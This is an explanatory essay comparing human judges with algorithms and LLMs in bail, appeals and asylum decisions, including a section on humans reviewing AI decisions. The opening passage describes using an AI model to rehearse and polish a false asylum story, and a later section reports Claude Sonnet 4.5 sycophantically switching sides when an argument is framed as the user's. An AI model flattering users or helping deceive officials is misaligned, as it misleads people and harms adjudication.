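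An applicant with a false story can also practice by asking an AI model to play the asylum officer, find weak points in the story and suggest details to fix them. An official who counts details or looks for a smooth account would then be easier to fool. The applicant would find it much harder to rehearse an answer about a record they don't know exists, but somebody has to find that record first.

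## Do judges know things about a case that an algorithm does not?

A judge who questions people well learns facts that aren't in any database. She may still decide worse than an algorithm that lacks those facts, because a hearing also gives her details that mislead her. Researchers have best measured whether this extra information helps or hurts overall in bail decisions.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. She can release him on his promise to return, attach conditions such as drug treatment, require bail money, or detain him. She mainly has to predict whether he will miss court or commit a new crime. If she releases him, court records later show whether he missed a hearing or was arrested again.

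Many judges see a risk assessment before they rule. The Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions use, adds up points for the defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history, as Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score*. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. Local rules turn these into a recommendation. An offer from the defendant's sister to drive him to court would not change the scores, the warning or the recommendation.

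In *Man and Machine*, a March 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what judges have and algorithms lack into facts about the case and noise. They count a gang tattoo and expressions of remorse as facts, and demeanor and fatigue as noise. But judges seem to read remorse poorly, so it may also be noise.

People have no obvious advantage when they see only recorded facts. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) compared lay people with algorithms at predicting who would reoffend. The two did about equally well on one dataset, but the algorithms did better on three others and when the list of risk factors was longer. If judges can beat an algorithm, it is probably because of something outside its data.

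### What a detained defendant would have done

Comparing a judge with an algorithm is hard because nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of those 800 (15%) miss court or are arrested again. An algorithm would also release 800, but only 700 of them are people the judge released, and 84 of those 700 missed court or were arrested again. The judge detained the other 100, so the records don't show how many of them would have done the same. The algorithm's failure rate could be anywhere from 10.5% (84 in 800), if none of them would have, to 23% (184 in 800), if all of them would have. It is lower than the judge's only if fewer than 36 of the 100 would have missed court or been arrested again.

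The 100 defendants the judge detained might not have behaved like released defendants with the same scores. Assuming they would have means assuming that the judge knew nothing useful beyond the score, which is the question in dispute. She may have detained them because she knew they had threatened witnesses.

Researchers can address this problem by using differences between judges. In many courts the shift schedule determines who hears a case, so lenient and strict judges receive similar defendants. Suppose a very lenient colleague receives a similar group of 1,000 people and releases 784 of the 800 whom the algorithm would release. If 100 of the 784 misbehave, then between 100 and 116 would misbehave if all 800 were released, or 12.5% to 14.5%. Even the highest figure is below the first judge's 15%, so the algorithm does better than that judge. Judges that lenient are rare, so researchers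 usually have to estimate the missing outcomes from the pattern across many judges.

Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues published the first large estimate of this kind in 2018, using bail cases from New York City. They trained a machine-learning model on released defendants and used differences in leniency between judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved. They tried a range of assumptions about people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that following the model could have cut either crime, which here mostly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those at 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced minor charges and treating low-risk people harshly when the charge was serious.

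Kleinberg's team also trained a model to imitate the judges, and its decisions reduced crime more than the judges' own. The model reproduced the judges' usual patterns without their private information, so their departures from those patterns in individual cases seem to have made their decisions worse on average.

These gains come from a simulation, and a judge may care about things the simulation leaves out, such as whether a defendant will lose his job if he is jailed. Ashesh Rambachan reanalyzed the data with weaker assumptions about judges' goals and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's where those mistakes occurred was an improvement, but whether it was better to replace every decision depended on policy preferences.

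### Judges who override the algorithm

A minority of judges may use private information well even when the average judge does not. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) looked for such judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges received an algorithm's advice. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

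A lenient judge may override the algorithm because she accepts more risk. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed from releasing the 85% with the lowest risk scores. To make this estimate, they took all defendants below a given score, plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate among those she released, and extended the trend line to a release rate of 100%.

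Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. This estimate depends on the partly random assignment of judges to cases, without which they could say only that the share was between 0% and 98%. On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. They report the same main findings in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

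The 90% is a share of judges, so a judge in that group may have made many good overrides that her bad ones outweighed. Angelova and colleagues also estimated that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. That figure is much less certain, with a plausible range of about 42% to 97%. If judges had released everybody, an estimated 14.7% would have misbehaved, compared with 15.9% of the people they actually released. This would mean the judges detained slightly safer people than they released, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

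The main result changed little when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes, or when they weighted each offense by its cost to society. When they relied less on extrapolation, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Against a more sophisticated algorithm, the share rose to 95%.

### What the better judges did differently

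The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. This was probably not just luck, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after a correction for noise. Years on the bench, political affiliation and a law degree made no significant difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

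Some of the judges in the better group were probably no better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to classify them reliably, so Angelova and colleagues labeled a judge "high-skill" unless there was at least a 90% chance that she did worse than the algorithm. As a group, the high-skill judges still had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm would have had, while the low-skill judges had 3.5 points more.

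High-skill and low-skill judges used the algorithm's data in much the same way. They overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. To see what else mattered, Angelova and colleagues repeated Kleinberg's exercise and built a model to imitate each group. The high-skill judges did better than the model that imitated them, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. This is the best evidence that private information helps some judges and hurts others.

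Some of that information was in the report that judges read before deciding. Low-skill judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult and people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, though both facts did predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, low-skill judges gave more weight to race, while high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could pay.

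The high-skill judges also ordered drug and alcohol conditions and supervision more often, and cash bail less often. Treatment may stop a defendant from reoffending, so a judge who orders it could have better results, and count as high-skill, without being any better at predicting who is dangerous.

Some judges also reacted to cases that had nothing to do with the defendant before them. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a killing, rape or other serious violence while awaiting trial on another charge, usually after being released by a different judge. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) finds that low-skill judges' release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, with a drop of about 12 points in the second. High-skill judges showed no drop.

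In the full sample, the extra detentions were mainly of defendants whom the algorithm rated low-risk, and affected non-white defendants much more than white ones. Detaining these people did not noticeably reduce misconduct among those still released. The judges may have feared a scandal of their own, or the violent case may have been fresh in their minds. The evidence that only low-skill judges overreacted is weaker than the evidence that judges overreacted at all, because the difference between low-skill and other judges falls just short of statistical significance if the two estimates are independent.

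Angelova and colleagues measured how well judges use extra facts on paper, but hardly tested what a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. Judges generally made up their minds from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked no questions.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, varied whether the judge saw the defendant's Public Safety Assessment score. Court staff numbered cases as they arrived, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that which cases came with a score was essentially random. By law the judge also had to consider facts outside the score, such as the defendant's ties to the community. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that cases entered the trial over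 30 months between 2017 and 2019.

Imai also co-wrote the main comparison of judges with the score. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without a deposit. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved without it, or gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved. They measured errors separately for missing court (18% of defendants), new crime (25%) and new violent crime (5%).

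Randomization partly solves the selective-labels problem, because the share of defendants who would behave on a signature bond should be about the same with and without the score. If judges with the score give signature bonds to more of these people, they must be demanding unnecessary cash from fewer. Researchers can therefore measure the change in the number of errors, though not the total.

Judges who saw the algorithm's score agreed with its recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often, but their error rates did not change significantly on any of the three outcomes.

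Replacing the judge with the score is harder to evaluate because no defendant in the trial had his bail set by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for each difference between the score and the judge. Using the score alone would clearly have led to more unnecessary cash bail. The score's overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for violent crime, but the overall comparison was less clear for missed court dates and new crime.

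They also asked Llama 3, an open LLM from 2024, to play a Dane County judge. It did even worse, requiring unnecessary cash far more often than the judge and making more errors overall. But the model was given only 12 recorded characteristics, the same inputs as the score. It had no account of the arrest or the hearing, and it had not been trained on how earlier defendants had behaved. The result is a reason not to give an LLM such a list and follow its answer, but it is little evidence of how a current model would do with the whole file.

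Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the trial as strong evidence that risk scores have little effect in practice. Ben-Michael and colleagues are more cautious. They used interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases and present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

### Why the studies disagree

In one study most judges lose to an algorithm, and in the other the judge beats it. They differ in several ways:

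| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 |
| Judge's choice | Release or detain | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Basis for the decision | Written report, usually before the hearing | First court hearing |
| Did judges see the score? | Always | In about half of cases |
| Algorithm's release rate | Set equal to the judge's | Whatever the local rules produced |
| Errors counted | Misconduct among those released | Misconduct and unnecessary cash bail |

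The release rate probably matters most when comparing a judge with an algorithm. If both release the same number of people, the one that releases fewer future offenders also detains fewer harmless people, so we can tell which did better without deciding which kind of error is worse.

In Dane County, among cases where the judge did not have the algorithm's score, the score would have recommended cash bail in 36% and the judge demanded it in 25%. If 5% of defendants would commit a violent crime on a signature bond, at least 31% of all the score's recommendations would be unnecessary demands for cash, compared with at least 20% of the judge's decisions. Giving everybody a signature bond would be wrong only 5% of the time. This measure gives the more lenient decision-maker a large advantage, even if it is no better at identifying which defendants would commit a violent crime.

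How the judge compares with the score therefore depends on how bad each error is. For missed court dates, the judge did clearly better only if one unnecessary cash bail order was at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. For violent crime, the judge did better even if unnecessary cash bail was only about a third as bad as a new violent offense. Below those values, the results were inconclusive. The score never did clearly better, whatever the weights, so a county would have no good reason to replace its judges with that score and those local rules. But a judge who does better than a harsh set of rules may still be worse than the score at ranking defendants by risk.

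Whether an algorithm is harsher or more lenient than judges may also depend on the place. Imai and colleagues ran a similar trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases, and there the judges were harsher than the algorithm. In 53% of the cases where judges did not see the score, they demanded cash when the score would have recommended release. They did the reverse in only 5%. In Dane County, those figures were 9% and 21%.

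The Dane County judge may also have had better private information, since the decision came after a live hearing. We can't tell from any of these studies whether that was the reason. To find out, researchers would have to vary whether judges held a hearing while keeping everything else the same.

### Could a court simply record what the judge knows?

Much of the information that judges have and the algorithm lacks is missing only because nobody has put it in the algorithm's data. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding the facts that skilled judges use.

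In the Utah trial, judges decided from paper files with no hearing, so Imai and colleagues could obtain everything the judges had seen. The most informative document was often a sworn statement from the arresting officer, a paragraph or two long. Older risk scores could not use prose, but Imai and colleagues used an LLM to turn these statements into numbers for their statistical analysis. In a court like that, an algorithm could be given every fact about the case that the judge has.

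Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, looked at what was missing from the data in Harris County, Texas, where magistrates do hold hearings. They built many simple models of each magistrate's bail decisions and set aside the cases, about 18%, that none of the good models predicted. Then they read the magistrates' written reasons in 100 of those cases. Every one involved a mistake on a form, a record from outside the county or a detail of the case that the data left out. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. Two other men faced the same family assault charge, but one had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, while the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby. The magistrate released only the first without cash bail.

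All of this was on the form, so a model could have read it. But the exercise doesn't show that these details improved the decisions. Manchanda and colleagues did not check what the defendants did afterwards, or whether the cases their models predicted correctly contained as many such details. Different magistrates reached the same result in similar cases only about 55% of the time, so a detail that decides a case for one may not matter to another.

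Adding more fields to a database may also fail to capture what good judges do. Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated the high-skill judges, who beat the algorithm by 1.5 points. Even with the extra facts from the written reports, the model accounted for almost none of that gap. Perhaps the judges combined the facts in ways the model missed, or noticed something the researchers hadn't coded.

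Some useful facts are also too rare for a statistical model to learn from. For example, a court may never see enough defendants whose sisters have promised to drive them to estimate how much that promise raises the chance that they appear. A judge relies on her general knowledge of families and cars, and an LLM could attempt the same kind of reasoning. If defendants learned that a promised ride to court counted in their favor, many more of them would mention one, and someone would have to check with the sister.

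The fact also has to come out, and it won't in a five-minute hearing without questions. A defendant may not mention his sister unless someone asks how he will get to court. That is a good reason to have someone talk to him before the decision, but a pretrial officer could do this and write down the answer for the judge or model that decides.

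## How do models and human judges differ on the same case?

Court records show whether a defendant released on bail came back, but no comparable record shows whether a judge interpreted the law correctly. Researchers can still give judges and AI models the same case file, change one detail at a time, and see which changes alter the decision.

### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A lower chamber had convicted the defendant of aiding and abetting war crimes. The judges had 55 minutes to read the file, affirm or reverse the conviction, and write brief reasons.

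The precedent in the file and the defendant varied at random. The precedent was an earlier appeal decision that favored either the prosecution or the defense. The defendant was either a regretful, conciliatory Croat or a hateful Serb nationalist. A judge might consider his attitude when choosing a sentence, but it had no legal bearing on his guilt.

The share of judges who affirmed the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

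In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and got the opposite result. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the judges with 91 students at elite US law schools and found the same pattern in the students as Posner and Saran found in GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, for example by telling it to consider sympathy or to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but its answers still treated the defendant's character as legally irrelevant.

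### Humane discretion or error?

One reading is that experienced judges know when the letter of the law would produce an injustice. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) treats departures from strict rules as essential to judging. Posner and Saran had the AI model Claude write this summary, then lightly edited it. Posner made a similar point in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Since the model decides like a law student, he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

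The experiment better fits the other reading, that the judges let an irrelevant fact decide whether a man was guilty. Sympathy can work against a defendant as well as for him, and here a hateful personality made the judges more likely to affirm the conviction. If they thought the defendant's character was a good reason to affirm or reverse, they could have said so in writing, and the losing side could have challenged it.

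Posner also objects that an AI model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. But the judges' reasons had the same defect.

Still, the judges did not necessarily ignore the law. The tribunal's appeal panels had disagreed about what aiding and abetting meant. The precedent favoring the defense was also weak, because its definition had not decided the earlier case. A judge could reasonably give it little weight, though that would not explain why the defendant's personality mattered.

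The 45-point gap may also be a poor guide to judges in general. With only about 15 judges per defendant, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 75 points. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, including the Americans, and the gap fell to nine points. The Americans were a tenth of this sample, so a 45-point gap among them would account for about half of the nine points. Outside the United States, some judges received a disguised version of the tribunal's real ruling on the same facts, which is about as strong as a precedent can be. They affirmed the conviction only six points less often than judges whose precedent pointed the other way. The nine-point and six-point differences could each be due to chance.

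In that experiment, the instructions for choosing a sentence included an example of 10, 25 or 40 years, picked at random. Judges who saw a higher number tended to impose longer sentences, an effect with no humane interpretation. AI models may share this weakness, known as anchoring. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found it in LLMs.

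### Newer models and a car accident

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 federal judges to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident involving two people. Some judges sat in a state that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in a state that uses a looser standard and applies the law of whichever state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

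Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. They add in a summary, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (posted by Lutzi, 2023), that judges who were supposed to apply the looser standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule anyway. The judges also showed some bias toward plaintiffs.

Posner and Saran later gave this case to newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally prescribed answer every time, under both the rule and the standard, but some other models did not.

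| Who decided | Case | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 US judges | War crimes | None detected | 45 points |
| 91 US law students | War crimes | Strong | Little or none |
| GPT-4o | War crimes | Strong | Little or none |
| 299 judges, seven countries | War crimes | 5 to 6 points, possibly chance | 9 points, possibly chance |
| 61 US judges | Car accident | Weak at best | None detected |
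| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Car accident | Followed every time | None |

The evidence that models follow formal rules more closely than judges do is therefore stronger than the evidence that judges are especially humane. But choosing between Kansas and Nebraska law is a narrow technical question. Posner and Saran counted every departure from the expected answer as an error, though they acknowledged that a judge who applies a flexible standard may be using the discretion it gives her.

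Models also don't act as formalists in every role. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had LLMs play jurors with different backgrounds and gave them emotional statements by defendants. The simulated jurors' early impressions were hard to shift, their ideology and affinity with the defendant influenced their verdicts, and a statement could help or hurt the defendant. A court that bought a model because GPT-4o ignored sympathy would need to test that model with the instructions the court planned to use.

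### How easily can a good advocate sway a model?

A hearing is a sham if the judge cannot be persuaded, but she should not simply side with the better lawyer either. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured where AI models fall between these extremes.

The researchers used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in which at least one judge had dissented. They treated a dissent as a sign that competent experts could disagree about the answer. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each, covering both sides of every case. For each trial, the researchers picked a case at random and paired arguments by two different advocates. Twenty models or versions of models then acted as judges.

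Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so a judge who paid no attention to the quality of the advocacy would side with each advocate about half the time. Suttle and Lillis defined persuadability as the distance from that even split. If two advocates meet *n* times before the same judge and win *m₁* and *m₂* times, it is:

|*m₁* − *m₂*| / 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 times out of 100, persuadability is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. The scale runs from 0, when the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when the same advocate always wins.

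Averaged across all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pair, the stronger advocate won 63% of the time before the least persuadable judge and over 90% before the most persuadable.

Larger models tended to be less persuadable than smaller ones from the same company, but there were exceptions. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest persuadability score of all when set to do minimal reasoning. This didn't reflect independent judgment, because the model changed its decision 58% of the time when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A low score can therefore come from a judge who holds to a considered view or from one who can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

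To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis asked each model for a decision without any arguments, then presented the case again with an argument only for the side the model had decided against. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI changed their answers 7% to 19% of the time. These companies' smaller models changed theirs 29% to 82% of the time, and the models with downloadable weights, large and small, did so 72% to 93% of the time. This is better evidence that the large commercial models form their own views.

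Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 55% to 66% of trials when the prompt also included its own earlier answer and presented the opposing argument as the user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. A hearing with two opposing sides largely removes the problem because there is no single user to please, but it would return if a judge drafted her decision by chatting with a model.

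The order of the arguments also affected the best models' decisions. Even the most stable, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its decision 11% of the time when the two sides swapped places. In a close case, a litigant could lose because of the order in which the model received the briefs. The test cases are hard, so easier ones should produce fewer changed decisions, and newer models may do better.

Some of the persuasion came from legal substance. In eight comparisons, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against a copy of itself, and only one of the two had seen the real lawyers' arguments. The one that had seen them won more often in all eight, though usually by a small margin. The models may also respond to things that people don't value. They ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive advocate, but neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments did. The graduates agreed with each other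 on only 100 of 180 pairs.

### The missing human comparison

Nobody seems to have run the same test on human judges, as Suttle and Lillis acknowledge. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a model that sides with the stronger advocate 60% of the time is more or less persuadable than the judge it would replace.

The nearest evidence on how much judges respond to skillful argument compares asylum applicants with and without lawyers. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that US immigration judges granted asylum to about 46% of applicants with a lawyer and 16% of those without one. But lawyers choose promising clients and find documents and witnesses for them, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of argument. The experiments with federal judges don't isolate it either, because they varied the law and the parties rather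 than the quality of the briefs.

Students would be a poor substitute for judges. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only fairly realistic experiments, particularly with real judges, are likely to show how courts behave. Spamann and colleagues recruited 299 judges at training seminars, although *The Judge Variable* (2025) says it is impractical to recruit judges for a test of their consistency because they tend to take offense. A similar group could decide Suttle and Lillis's 15 cases, with each judge receiving arguments by randomly chosen advocates.

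### How much human judges differ from one another

Some models give a different decision when the order of the briefs is swapped, which an ideal judge would not do. Real courts are also inconsistent, and some of the starkest evidence comes from asylum cases. *Refugee Roulette* reported that Colombians in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

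Spamann and colleagues point out that such differences imply a minimum amount of error or of uncertainty in the law. If the two Miami judges heard similar claims and each claim had one right answer, they would disagree about at least 83 claims in every 100, and one of them would be wrong each time. Their error rates would therefore average at least 41.5%. The real figure could be lower if their caseloads differed or some claims had no single right answer.

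In 2016 TRAC, a research group that collects immigration court data, reported that denial rates in San Francisco still ranged from about 9% to 97% depending on the judge. Judges can also shift together. TRAC found that the national grant rate fell from about 38% in August 2024 to 19% a year later, though changes in policy, in which judges were serving or in the mix of applicants could each have contributed.

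The order of cases may also affect human judges. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* cites research in which approving one asylum claim made a judge less likely to approve the next, as if several deserving applicants in a row were unlikely.

The most famous example of human inconsistency rests on weaker evidence. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analyzed 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole, by eight Israeli judges. Prisoners won about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a meal break. Many people concluded that judges are more likely to deny parole when they are hungry.

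Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers, who won less often, usually came last before a break. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favorable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before lunch would produce some of the decline without being hungry or tired. The pattern in the data is real, but the study can't show that food caused it, and an effect this large makes other causes more plausible. There is enough evidence of human inconsistency without this study.

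### Shared and scattered errors

If courts used one model everywhere, an applicant's chances would depend much less on which judge heard her case. But the model would also make the same mistakes in every court. A single model and a group of judges can therefore have very different consequences even if their error rates are identical.

Take 1,000 applicants who all deserve asylum, and suppose that 100 of them reveal the worst thing that happened to them only late in the interview. Human judges wrongly reject 10% of the 1,000, and which applicants they reject depends only on the judge. The model rejects all 100 late disclosers and nobody else. Each system makes 100 mistakes. Now let every rejected applicant have a fresh hearing before another judge, or another copy of the model:

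| | Wrongly rejected at first | Still rejected after a second hearing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judges with independent errors | 100 | 10 |
| Copies of one model | 100 | 100 |

Majority votes work the same way. A panel of three such judges would wrongly reject only 28 of the 1,000, while three copies of the model would still reject 100. The copies' agreement would look like confirmation but add no information.

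Real judges fall somewhere in between, because they share some errors, such as disbelieving honest people who look evasive. If 50 of the judges' 100 mistakes were of this kind, about 53 people would still lose after a second hearing. Copies of a model don't always give the same answer either. Without arguments to consider, the models that Suttle and Lillis tested gave their usual answer in 71% to 97% of trials. A second run may correct a mistake in a close case, but it won't help when the model reliably makes the same mistake.

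Shared errors are also easier to exploit. A lawyer can't rehearse in front of the judge, but with access to the model the courts use, she could test fifty versions of an argument and file the best one. An applicant whose lawyer didn't know to do this would be at a disadvantage in every court in the country.

On the other hand, a shared error is easier to fix once somebody finds it. In the example, one correction could protect all 100 late disclosers, while a court would have to retrain its judges one by one. But the error is harder to find when no judge decides such a case differently. A court could look for it by changing one detail in a test file, as Spamann and Klöhn did, or by sending a random sample of cases to people who have not seen the model's answer.

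## Do people who review an AI system's decisions catch its mistakes?

Most proposals for human oversight ask people to review a machine's decisions rather than decide cases themselves. A reviewer starts with the machine's answer and has to find a reason to reject it, instead of working from the evidence to an answer of her own. She usually has less time too, because saving time is often why the agency bought the system. Evidence that someone decides cases well therefore doesn't show that she would be good at catching a machine's mistakes.

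*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. A reviewer may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable the reviewer is. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

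Whether review helps depends on both tendencies. Suppose a machine is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *f* of its mistakes and spoils a share *s* of its correct decisions. Accuracy after the review is:

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

This is higher than *a* only if *f*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the machine is right 70% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 2.3 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. If it is right 95% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely. Such a machine would get 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer who corrected 40 of them would still lower accuracy if she overturned 48 of the 950 correct ones. She might still be worth having if the mistakes she corrected were much worse than the ones she made.

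### Overruling an automated lie detector

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, tested whether people could improve a program's judgments about who was lying. Participants online described either their own most important plan for the coming week or somebody else's, which they pretended was theirs. The researchers trained a fairly simple program on counts of different types of words in 1,313 statements, and it classified 69% of a separate set correctly.

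Next, 586 people judged statements from that separate set by moving a slider between "certainly truthful" and "certainly deceptive." For some, the slider started in the middle. For others, it started at the program's estimate, and some of these people could move it anywhere while the rest could move it by at most 10 points out of 100. Each statement got about three judgments under each condition, and the researchers averaged them.

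| Who judged | Accuracy | Truths recognized | Lies recognized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Program alone | 69% | 60% | 76% |
| People alone | 50% | 78% | 24% |
| People free to overrule the program | 51% | 76% | 25% |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 74% | 60% |

People who could overrule the program did about as badly as people who had never seen its estimate. They reversed 114 of its 215 correct verdicts (53%) and 51 of its 95 wrong ones (54%), so they showed no ability to tell which verdicts were wrong. They mostly moved the slider toward "truthful," which fits the truth bias people show without a machine. They also didn't improve the program's least certain verdicts. The 10-point limit worked better mainly because it kept people from changing the program's estimate much.

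Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped that people would notice implausible details, such as a traveler's plan to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which has no Underground station. But the reviewers knew little about the strangers' plans, had only a short text to read and couldn't ask questions. An asylum officer with a fingerprint record would be in a much better position. The experiment is a good reason not to rely on a judge's impression of a witness to correct a lie-detection score. It is less informative about a judge who can check the score against evidence.

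### Recommendations and blame

People largely ignored the machine in that experiment, so automation bias wasn't the problem. Judges do sometimes follow recommendations, and they may have reasons besides trust.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky's bail law. Court officers already told judges over the phone whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants, and officers calculated risk the same way as before. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk."

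The share of lenient decisions rose from 31% to about 46% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Part of this rise may have occurred because the new law also required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that they had already been doing so in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, she found that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, those just below the high-risk cutoff. Lenient decisions were rare in these cases, so a 40% increase is only about six percentage points.

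Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame for a mistake than judges who depart from it. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a man freed on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics pointed out that the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment.

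The Kentucky data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may have taken the recommendation as the legislature's view of how lenient to be, or avoided the small effort of giving a reason. The study also doesn't show that judges overlooked mistakes, since releasing more low-risk people may have been an improvement. But if Albright is right, reviewers have the same incentive to follow a wrong recommendation as a right one.

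Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores. In the Dane County cases that Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed, judges who saw the score departed from its recommendation about a quarter of the time. But judges can disagree with an algorithm often and still miss its mistakes. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges who overrode their algorithm did worse than it would have.

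### When do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. In most of the experiments, people saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision, much as an official does when reviewing a recommendation.

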